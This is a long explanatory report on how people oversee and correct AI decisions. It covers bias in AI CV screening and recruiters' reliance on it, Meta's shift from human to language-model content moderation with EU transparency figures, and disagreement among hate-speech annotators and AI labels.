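Hiding names is the most obvious difference between Jobindex and the two experiments, but it explains less than it seems to. Hiding gender makes it harder for recruiters to act on their own prejudice, which may be why their searches were more balanced than the AI's list, but it doesn't stop them from accepting a biased list. If Wilson and colleagues had removed the names and club memberships from the CVs, participants could still have followed the AI's recommendations, and would have been even less likely to notice that the recommended candidates were all white.

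Because recruiters couldn't see gender, though a CV may contain hints, it is also less convincing that they aimed for diversity, consciously or not, as Kaya and Bogers suggest they may have. It seems more likely that recruiters judged suitability better than the program did, and that some of the men it ranked highly were poor matches. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the program learned old biases from the time when recruiters still saw names and photographs. Jobindex could test the effect of hiding these details by comparing recruiters' searches from before and after the change in September 2021.

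Recruiters' freedom to look beyond the AI's list probably mattered. Participants in the Commission's experiment had to choose one of two applicants, and Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose three of five. A Jobindex recruiter who disliked the AI's list could search the whole database, and the people found that way were the most balanced group. But recruiters also improved on the AI when choosing from its list, raising the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791. Choosing lower-ranked names at random would not have raised it, because the full list of 100 was less balanced than its top.

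Time is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested it. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate. At Jobindex, the ratio rose from 0.734 for the CVs that appeared on recruiters' screens to 0.783 for those they opened and 0.854 for the candidates they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to closer attention, but recruiters open and contact the candidates who seem most suitable, so it could instead reflect better matching. To separate the effect of time from that of matching, the portal could give recruiters more time on randomly chosen vacancies.

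An artificial setting alone does not explain why people copy AI in laboratory studies, because the Commission's experiment also took place in one and its participants mostly ignored the advice. Professional experience is not an obvious explanation for the difference either, since Wilson and colleagues found no sign that people who had hired before resisted the AI better.

The information available to reviewers may be more important. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were equally good, so almost nothing but the recommendation distinguished them. The Commission's applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and Jobindex recruiters could compare whole careers. If this explanation is right, a biased program does most harm among candidates of similar quality, who make up much of the middle of a large pile of applications.

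Language models can favour one of two equally good candidates. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on pairs of CVs in which the candidates were either equally good or clearly unequal. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs, but the nine models did not reliably decline to choose when the candidates were equal. A reviewer who sees one of two equally good candidates marked as better is in much the same position as Wilson and colleagues' participants.

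The direction of the bias is also unpredictable. The earlier simulation behind the moderate recommendations, described in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025), found significant discrimination, especially against Black men. Castleman and colleagues found that some models favoured Black and women candidates in certain occupations, including software engineering. The models in the audit described by Knowledge at Wharton rated women and people of colour above white men. All of these models are older than the best ones now on sale, and a newer one could be biased in either direction. A reviewer who assumes that AI favours men, and corrects for it, may therefore increase an existing bias towards women.

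### Recruiters who feel in control

In all three studies, the reviewer at least knew which output came from the AI. This is less clear in ordinary recruiting. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. Nearly all felt that they made the decisions, but many used AI to write the job description, interview questions and scoring guide, and then to summarise what each candidate had said.

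One recruiter described a tool that looks for patterns among people the company has talked to, builds an ideal profile from them, and drafts a job description and an interview plan. If the earlier candidates were mostly men from a few universities, the profile may reflect that. A reviewer who carefully scores every applicant against the interview plan would then reproduce the bias, and override rates would not reveal it because the tool gave the reviewer no recommendation to override.

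Other recruiters had delegated the screening itself. One said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved, yet she still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it. Another did not think she needed to double-check the applicants her filter removed. Under Baum and Laux's test, this second recruiter is out of the loop for those applicants, however carefully she reads the rest. Any gap the filter creates between groups will remain unless she favours the group it disadvantaged.

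Distrust of CVs can also increase bias. Several recruiters had become suspicious of CVs that matched a job too perfectly, because applicants now use AI to tailor them. Some relied instead on gut instinct or on whether a person would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues cite earlier research linking judgements of culture fit to unintentional discrimination. One recruiter admitted that her own bias was present in all her hiring. A recruiter who overrides an AI on such grounds is exercising independent judgement, but this doesn't necessarily make the result fairer.

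In one case, AI also seemed to correct a person. A chief executive had not wanted to hire an applicant because someone on the executive's team already knew her. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who did very well on a take-home test, and the executive hired her. The interviews can't show how often this happens, since they rely on what only 22 volunteers remembered and were willing to say, and three of them withheld details because of company policy.

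### Acting before the reviewer sees a CV

People can also address bias earlier, for instance by changing the training data or the criteria. Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, examined 100 conference papers from 2018 to 2024 that proposed ways to reduce bias in AI. They divide people's roles into governance, technical work and operation. In recruiting, a manager might decide which requirements a program may use, an engineer might rebalance its training examples, and a recruiter might override its choices.

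The first two roles affect every applicant, including those no recruiter would see. People in these roles can also notice that a requirement such as ten years of unbroken employment excludes many mothers. But a fair program is not enough if its users have their own preferences, as Gaudeul and colleagues found with nationality. In an earlier study cited by Kaya and Bogers, AI shortlists with equal numbers of men and women reduced gender bias in some professions, but the bias persisted in others where people had strong preferences.

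Hashky and Ragan left out most research on reviewers' biases, such as anchoring, and papers that detect bias without reducing it. Their review therefore shows where people can intervene, but not whether a recruiter's override is more likely to remove bias or add it. An employer can test this by hiding the AI's recommendations for a random selection of vacancies and comparing the parity ratios with those for the rest. The ratios must include everyone who applied, because the shortlist leaves out people the AI has already rejected.

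## Content moderation at Meta: from human reviewers to AI review

Software already made most of Meta's decisions to remove posts before 2026. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts, comments and other unpaid items in the EU, and automated systems made 81% of those decisions, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). People still made most of the decisions to remove bullying and threats, where the meaning often depends on context. In 2026 Meta began to hand much of the remaining human work to language models. The company reports that the models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, but some employees say the models remove harmless posts, especially in languages other than English. Both could be true, because Meta has published only average test results, which could hide higher error rates in some languages.

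### The path of one comment

Suppose that somebody in Milan reads about a restaurant with rats in the kitchen and comments, in Italian, "They should burn the place down." Under the system Meta described before the 2026 changes, the comment could go through these steps:

1. Software checks the comment. Some tools look for accounts that post too fast, or for copies of things Meta has removed before. Neither helps with a new sentence, so a classifier estimates how likely the comment is to break a rule, such as the one against inciting violence.
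2. A separate system turns that estimate into an action, as Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) explains. It can delete the comment, demote it (show it to fewer people), send it to a reviewer or leave it alone.
3. If the comment goes to a reviewer, it joins a queue. Meta orders the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.
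4. A reviewer decides and records which rule the comment broke. The decision also becomes training data for the classifier.
5. If Meta removes the comment, the writer can ask for another review. If Meta leaves it up, anyone who reported it can ask for one.
6. If Meta removed the comment, people may label it again as part of a sample. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties.

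People review whatever reaches the queue. If the software deletes the comment in the second step, nobody at Meta reads it unless the writer complains or it is picked for a sample.

Since 2020, Meta has automatically removed posts of every kind that have an "extremely high likelihood of violation", according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta routes by threshold, as Texas does with essays, but it can also demote a post without a reviewer. Texas sends people the answers its engine is least sure about, whereas Meta moves a post up the review queue if it probably breaks the rules. Meta's approach probably corrects fewer of the classifier's mistakes, but it puts likely violations first, and a threat that thousands of people are sharing does more harm while it waits.

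People also check new tools before Meta uses them to remove posts. Meta first runs a tool on current posts without removing anything, records what it would have removed, and has reviewers judge those choices. Once the tool is live, engineers track how many people appeal and how many succeed. If the numbers are unusual, engineers may send a sample to reviewers or switch the tool off.

Facebook users in the EU can ensure that a person reviews a post by reporting it as illegal rather than as a breach of Facebook's own rules. Facebook received about 654,000 reports of allegedly illegal content from users in the first half of 2025 and manually reviewed all of them except duplicates, which got the same answer as the original report.

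### How much the software decided

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires large platforms to publish how many decisions they automate and how many they reverse. The table gives Facebook's figures for the first half of 2025. The last column is the number of posts restored after a complaint divided by the number of complaints.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Restored, per 100 complaints |
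|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 27 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 55 |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68% | 27 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 16 |
| All removals, including other reasons | 23,800,120 | 81% | 35 |

Spam makes up nearly half of the total. Without spam, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. The automated share for violence and incitement was 11%, so if Facebook had removed the Milan comment in early 2025, a person would probably have made the decision.

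These percentages cover only removals. They exclude posts that reviewers read and left up, and the far larger number that a classifier passed without human review.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Facebook restored 786,034 posts after 2,253,559 complaints, or 35%. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) gives a similar figure for all platforms: they reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed since the Act came into application. As with the Texas rescores, this doesn't mean that a third of all decisions were wrong, because people choose which ones to challenge. The restored posts equal about 3% of everything Facebook removed in those six months. (Some of the complaints concern earlier removals, so this is approximate.)

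The share of removed posts that are restored on appeal can also understate the error rate, because some people whose posts were wrongly removed don't complain. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly. Thirty of the 90 writers complain, and so do 60 people whose posts did break the rules. If reviewers judge every complaint correctly, they restore 30 posts, which is 33% of complaints and 3% of removals, although 9% of removals were wrong. If only 30 removals had been wrong, and all 30 writers had complained along with the same 60 others, the platform would have published the same figures despite making a third as many errors.

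A random sample can distinguish these cases. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about 9% of the actions against Facebook posts were mistakes. That figure is worldwide and a year newer than the EU data, but if the EU error rate in 2025 was similar, appeals corrected fewer than half of the wrongful removals.

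Meta also reports a much smaller figure. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The denominator is hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which no classifier would have acted on, so the 9% figure is more useful to someone whose post was removed.

Comparing the rows of the table is also risky. Reviewers restored 55 posts per 100 complaints about nudity and only 12 per 100 about hateful conduct. Automation alone doesn't explain such differences, because software made nearly all of the removals for both nudity and spam, and the figure for spam was 27. A second reviewer can quickly see that a classifier has mistaken a painting for pornography, but may simply share the first reviewer's view of an insult that some readers find hateful and others don't.

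Meta also seems to reverse its decisions more often when it was less certain at the start. When users complained that Facebook had demoted a post as hateful, Facebook lifted the demotion in 46% of cases, compared with 12% for removals. Facebook may demote the posts it is less certain about, which would explain the difference.

Meta publishes one more measure, the share of automatic removals that it later reverses for any reason, and warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". For posts on Facebook, this share varied widely by language:

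| Language | Automatic removals later reversed |
|---|---|
| Slovenian | 5.9% |
| Romanian | 6.0% |
| Polish | 9.7% |
| English | 10.7% |
| German | 18.5% |
| Spanish | 20.6% |
| Italian | 23.1% |
| Maltese | 24.7% |

The overall figure for Facebook and Instagram together is 4.1%, lower than for any single language, so it must include many removals that the language figures leave out, perhaps spam or pictures without text.

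Facebook reversed automatic removals in Italian almost four times as often as in Romanian. The classifier may be worse at Italian, Italian users may complain more, or the reviewers who handle their complaints may reverse removals more readily. Meta could clarify this by publishing the classifier's precision for each language, since it already labels samples in several.

Complaints can also reveal posts that a platform should have removed. In the same period, Facebook received 1.94 million complaints from people who had reported a post that it decided to leave up, almost as many as it received from the writers of removed posts. It then removed 190,252 of the reported posts, or 10%. Appeals can therefore correct many missed violations, but only if someone sees the post, reports it and then appeals. In a private group of like-minded people, members may never report a threat.

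### The rule that a person must take part in complaints

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to have qualified staff supervise their decisions on complaints and not to rely on automated means alone. The rule covers complaints about removed or demoted posts and closed accounts, and complaints from people who wanted something removed.

A platform can still use software to sort complaints or suggest an answer. The Act doesn't set a minimum reading time or require the platform to hide the first decision from the reviewer. A reviewer who sees "removed for incitement" above the Milan comment is in the same position as the participants in the laboratory experiments who saw a label before forming a view. The median time to decide a complaint across Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours, but this presumably includes time in the queue, so it doesn't measure how long anyone spent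 reading.

Closed accounts lead to more complaints than any other kind of decision. Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in six months, 97% of them automatically and nearly all for what Meta calls account integrity. It received 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts, or about 21,000 a day, and restored 861,537 accounts. In March 2026, Meta promised to keep human reviewers for appeals against disabled accounts, which at this volume means a great deal of work.

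Sources disagree about whether account holders who appeal reach a person. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that the only way to appeal was often through more AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people make the final decision on such appeals. Both could be true if software handles the early stages and many people give up before the last one. In the EU, using software alone to reject a complaint would break the rule in Article 20, but users elsewhere have only Meta's promise that a person will decide.

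EU users who lose an appeal to the platform can go to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which also hears disputes about posts that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The 52% is an even poorer guide to ordinary decisions than the 35%, because it comes from so few cases, brought by people determined enough to appeal twice. But unlike Meta's own reviewers, these reviewers don't work for the company whose decisions they check.

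### What changed in 2026

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would introduce each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still write the policies, test the systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as whether to report something to the police.

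Meta's announcement included results from early tests. In a test on adult sexual solicitation, AI found twice as much of it as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The other results concern scams, fake celebrity accounts and stolen accounts, where the AI can combine clues such as a new location and a changed password. None of the published results covers threats or hateful speech, where a reader has to work out what somebody meant.

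By June, language models were handling half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise the share to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the 90% as a goal for content review in general, but The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* also limits it to some types of content.

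The half refers to cases that Meta would previously have sent to human reviewers. Older classifiers were already removing most spam and nudity without a reviewer, so the language models are taking over the posts that were too hard or too sensitive for those classifiers. If the Milan comment were posted today, a language model might well review it in the fourth step instead of a person.

The number of Meta's moderators for the EU has also fallen by 23%, from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in the company's next report, according to Social Media Today. In May Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, including some in the teams that deal with abuse of its platforms, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by APC, a network of digital rights groups. APC fears that the effects will be worst in countries where online hatred has already led to violence.

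In November, employees described the results to the Guardian. Harrison Dupré's summary of their account, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), reports that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts that should stay up, and that users find it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Some teams are very short-staffed, but summaries of the Guardian article differ on the extent. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that they have lost half or two-thirds.

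The same article cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the monthly rate. Such groups rely mainly on people reporting cases to them, so part of the rise may come from more people knowing where to report. The employees have direct experience of the system, but they can't easily judge whether the failures they deal with are typical, and some have seen colleagues lose their jobs to it.

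### What an average can hide

In response to the Guardian, Meta said that on average its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations in testing. It had given the Financial Times the same figures in June, so they don't show how the systems performed as Meta extended them over the summer and autumn.

The improvement is also smaller than it may sound. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. An AI that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer wrongful removals would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%. The AI would catch 90 more harmful posts, and the gain would be worth having across millions of posts, but it would still make most of the wrongful removals.

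Mistakes can also fall on average while rising sharply for some users. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 900 of them in widely spoken languages and 100 in smaller ones. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, the total is 720 plus 150, or 870, exactly 13% fewer. The company's figure would be correct even if an employee who works on the smaller languages saw moderation get much worse.

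Meta could largely settle the matter by publishing its results by language, type of violation and group of users. It says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It does not say how well the new systems perform in each language. For people who use less common languages, the right comparison may be with a reviewer who relied on machine translation, or with no review at all, so even a mediocre model could be an improvement.

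It would also help to know who decided which answers were correct. Meta says that it compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If their decisions are the reference labels, "fewer mistakes than humans" means that the AI agrees with senior reviewers more often than ordinary reviewers do. That is a reasonable test of whether the AI applies Meta's rules as Meta intends, but it can't show whether the senior reviewers understood the content correctly, for example a joke in Sicilian dialect.

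Small changes in how people label posts can greatly change the published figures. In late 2025, nudity's estimated share of what people saw on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trained the reviewers who label the samples and how it organised their work, so the posts may have changed very little.

Meta then began using AI to help with this measurement too, which complicates its best evidence for language models. Between late 2025 and mid-2026, the estimated share of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. They may well have done so, but if similar models both remove the posts and label the samples, they are likely to miss the same pictures, and the measured share will fall further than the real one.

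Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for moderation, according to heise online. Meta hasn't said which model produced the 13% figure, and a test of one model doesn't establish how well another will perform.

Both the old and the new models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer new examples of how they interpret new slang or political slogans. It could make up for this by paying people to label a random sample of current posts, which would also give it the error rates it needs for each language.

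The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked Meta to be more open within days of the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. They also warn that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. They want regular audits of the models' performance in practice, with people correcting mistakes so that Meta can retrain the models.

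### The people who do the reading

One argument for automation, regardless of its accuracy, is that it could spare moderators from spending their days looking at disturbing material. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

Working conditions have been a particular grievance in Kenya, where a contractor employed moderators for Facebook. In a 2022 lawsuit, a moderator accused Meta and the contractor of human trafficking, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*. The moderator alleged that the job advertisements didn't mention moderating Facebook or looking at graphic material. Meta says its contracts require good pay and working conditions, and that reviewers can get counselling and round-the-clock support.

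Classifiers can prevent some of the harm to reviewers that counselling treats only afterwards. Matching software can remove copies of known child abuse images without anyone having to look at them. People still made about 87,000 of Facebook's EU removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity over six months in early 2025. Meta wants to give AI tasks such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, and Aswad and colleagues list sparing reviewers this material as a possible benefit.

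Automation can't eliminate the exposure, because people still have to check the AI, but checking only a sample would reduce it greatly. Checking one in twenty of those 87,000 removals would have meant looking at about 4,400 items. Meta could also divide the checks so that nobody does them all day. Contractors who lose their jobs gain little from this, and heise online reports that contractors are the first to be cut.

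The argument for automating review to protect reviewers is strongest for pictures and videos, which are often horrible and whose meaning is often clear. It is weaker for comments like the one from Milan, although reading threats and insults all day can also wear people down. People made 89% of Facebook's removals for violence and incitement because a sentence can be a threat or a joke depending on who wrote it and to whom. If Meta wants to spare its reviewers the most harm at the least risk to its users, it should automate the review of pictures and videos first and of such comments last.

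## Hate speech labels: whose judgement a classifier should match

A company that calls its classifier aligned with human judgement usually means that the classifier gives the same labels as people did. This goal is clear enough for spam, which most people recognise, but people disagree much more about hate speech. If a gay man greets his friends online with an old slur for gay men, some readers see affection and others see abuse, and some of those who object are gay themselves. A classifier cannot match them all, so its developers have to choose whose judgement it will reproduce.

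On ordinary comments, language models' labels don't consistently match one demographic group's judgements more closely than another's. The models do much worse on reclaimed slurs and in some languages, but people also disagree a good deal about such posts. Showing people the model's label before they choose their own makes them agree with it more, which can make the model look better than it is.

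### How several opinions become one label

A research team or platform usually starts with guidelines that define hate speech and give examples. Several annotators, often three or five, then label each post separately, and the majority's answer becomes the reference label. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used this method on an unusually large scale in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Three trained native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, using Twitter's policy on hateful conduct as the definition.

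A majority vote gives a post the same label whether the annotators split two to one or agree unanimously. The result also depends on which annotators are asked. If 40% of all possible annotators consider a post hateful, a panel of three will label it hateful about 35% of the time. Suppose that only members of one group recognise a coded insult, and that they make up an eighth of the annotators. A panel of three will include at least two of them about 4% of the time, so the vote will nearly always label the insult harmless.

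Much of the disagreement concerns how bad a post is. *HateXplain* is a widely used collection of posts that annotators labelled hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that 42.6% of the disagreement in it was over whether a post was hateful or offensive. Two models trained on the data were over 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on those where annotators agreed. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a label decided by one vote could easily have been different.

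Researchers often combine such collections, which hides more of the disagreement. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) merged ten datasets with different definitions and reduced their labels to "safe" and "unsafe". Both "hateful" and "offensive" posts from HateXplain became unsafe, which removed the distinction its annotators had disagreed about. One merged post reads "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child". Its reference label is unsafe, perhaps because "yellow" can be a racial insult. OpenAI's moderation model and Meta's Llama Guard both labelled it safe, which the test counts as a mistake.

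### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement between two raters can look high simply because most posts are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 100 of 1,000 posts hateful, and agree on 60 of them.

| | Rater B: hateful | Rater B: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
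| Rater A: not hateful | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They give the same label to 920 of the 1,000 posts (60 hateful and 860 not hateful), so raw agreement is 92%. If each had picked 100 posts at random to label hateful, both would say "hateful" for 1% of posts (0.1 × 0.1) and "not hateful" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.92 − 0.82 = 0.10) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (1 − 0.82 = 0.18), or 0.56.

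A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. By a common convention, 0.56 is moderate agreement, which is a better description of these raters than 92% because they disagreed about 80 of the 140 posts that at least one of them called hateful. If each rater had marked half of the posts hateful, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84, so kappas are hard to compare between samples with very different shares of hateful posts.

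Kappa also can't tell whether the raters are right. Two people who both mistake the same harmless slang for abuse will agree perfectly.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Early classifiers were biased against African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts the main findings. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in this dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Part of the bias came from the annotators, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect.

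Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, one of the older models still available, and found that its toxicity scores were on average 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. How many people this affects depends on the threshold for removing a post. If a harmless post scores 0.30 in standard English and 0.54 in dialect, a threshold of 0.5 removes only the second, while a threshold of 0.6 leaves both up but also misses more real abuse. A milder form of the problem appears in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately, on average, for texts in African American Language than for texts in mainstream English.

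Annotators' backgrounds also affect how many comments they want removed. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) analysed 16,221 Americans' judgements of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Comparing people who had judged the same comments, they estimated that women would remove 33% of comments and men 30%. The figure was 39% for Asian, 35% for Black and 33% for Hispanic respondents, all higher than for white respondents. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents would remove 33%, and everyone else 31%. Because these gaps are small, most of the disagreement is between people in the same group.

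The effect of politics seems to depend on the target. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), annotators further to the right were somewhat more likely to label posts about US elections as hate speech. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Personality may matter too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which people who strongly tended to put themselves down labelled more messages as harmful.

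Members of the group that a slur targets also disagree about its meaning. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed, using them with pride or affection. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the slur for gay men and 0.06 for the n-word. Only 21 people took part, recruited mainly through networks for AI researchers, so the exact figures could differ with another group. Even so, such low agreement suggests that a community doesn't have one view that a classifier could learn.

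### How closely language models match people

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared three language models with individual annotators on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The models' estimated chance of agreeing with an annotator was between 46% and 55% for every gender, racial and educational group. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness, but more with annotators of other races on one set of toxic comments. The best predictor of agreement by far was how much people disagreed with each other about the text. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers who use these models as annotators need not worry much about under-representing particular groups.

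High average agreement on ordinary comments can hide poor agreement on an unusual kind of speech. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight models on the 300 posts from the study of reclaimed slurs. Four were general language models, such as GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. Each model's output had to show whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. Kappa with the annotators' majority label ranged from -0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly every model. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, and only when the prompt defined both uses.

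These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the reference labels are least reliable where the models did worst. If annotators hardly agree about the n-word, their majority vote depends partly on who took part, and no classifier could match it closely. WildGuard, one of the worst performers, was designed to check requests to chatbots, not to classify posts. The researchers counted a post as derogatory whenever WildGuard classified it as a harmful request, which it did for every reclaimed post. The other models are old or small by current standards. The study does show that a platform could get very different decisions about the same post by changing supplier.

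Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers in eight languages on a roughly representative mix of tweets, of which only about 0.29% were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets, but only by flagging a great many harmless ones. The classifiers performed particularly poorly in non-European languages. They also did worse in English than in several other European languages, although developers have far more English data to train on.

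Newer models may do better, but the labels will still be a problem, because even trained annotators following one policy agreed only moderately on where hate speech begins. Most of the classifiers' false positives were rude or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group.

The older trained classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets than for deciding which ones were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. In a sample of 100,000 tweets, reviewers who read the top 3,200 would find about 145 of the 290 hateful ones. That is one in every 22 tweets they read, compared with one in 345 if they read at random.

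### Slowing down on the same posts

People and language models also seem to find the same cases hard. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) showed each of 1,854 US adults 15 pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The posts varied in topic, slur (if any), replies, likes, and the author's race and gender. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, judged the same pairs.

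When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to choose, and the models' reasoning was 51% to 306% longer. This is probably because people and models can choose quickly when one post contains a much worse word, but otherwise have to weigh other things. In a sample of summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, the posts' topic came up in 95% of cases where the slurs were the same and 78% where they differed. The correlation between a person's time and the length of a model's reasoning was weak for single decisions, at 0.15 to 0.19, but rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs.

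Finding the same pairs hard doesn't show that models share people's values, because they can still choose differently. Where the two posts differed most in offensiveness, the models chose the same post as the person in 84% to 97% of pairs. On the fifth of pairs where a model reasoned longest, it agreed with the person in only 51% to 63%, when chance would give 50%. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first more often than the models did. The high agreement on easy pairs may show only that models and people can both tell which word is ruder.

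Long reasoning could still be a good signal for deciding which posts to send to a person, since it tends to occur in the kinds of cases where a model's answer is less likely to match a person's. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) looks for a similar signal by prompting copies of one model to judge a post from different perspectives. If the copies disagree, the post goes to a person. The paper treats such disagreement as a sign that the decision depends on one's perspective, and doesn't claim that the copies represent the range of human values. Because the copies are all the same model, they may also miss the same things.

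### When people correct the AI's labels

Many teams now save time by having a model suggest labels for people to correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves so that they could control the mistakes. Every question had a right answer, unlike many questions about hate speech.

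Each participant checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and half could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers scored everyone on the last seven tables.

The quality of the early suggestions made no difference to how people treated the later ones. The bonus had no clear effect either. People who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They let more mistakes through but also changed fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. That small difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

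About 1,200 participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The more sceptical half caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more of its correct suggestions. A team of AI enthusiasts may therefore be a poor choice for checking AI. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics might explain their results.

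People caught 82% of misspelt numbers, but just 31% of mistakes they could recognise only if they understood the rules for counting emissions. Mistakes in hate speech labels are often of the second kind, because a reviewer has to know the policy to see that a label breaks it.

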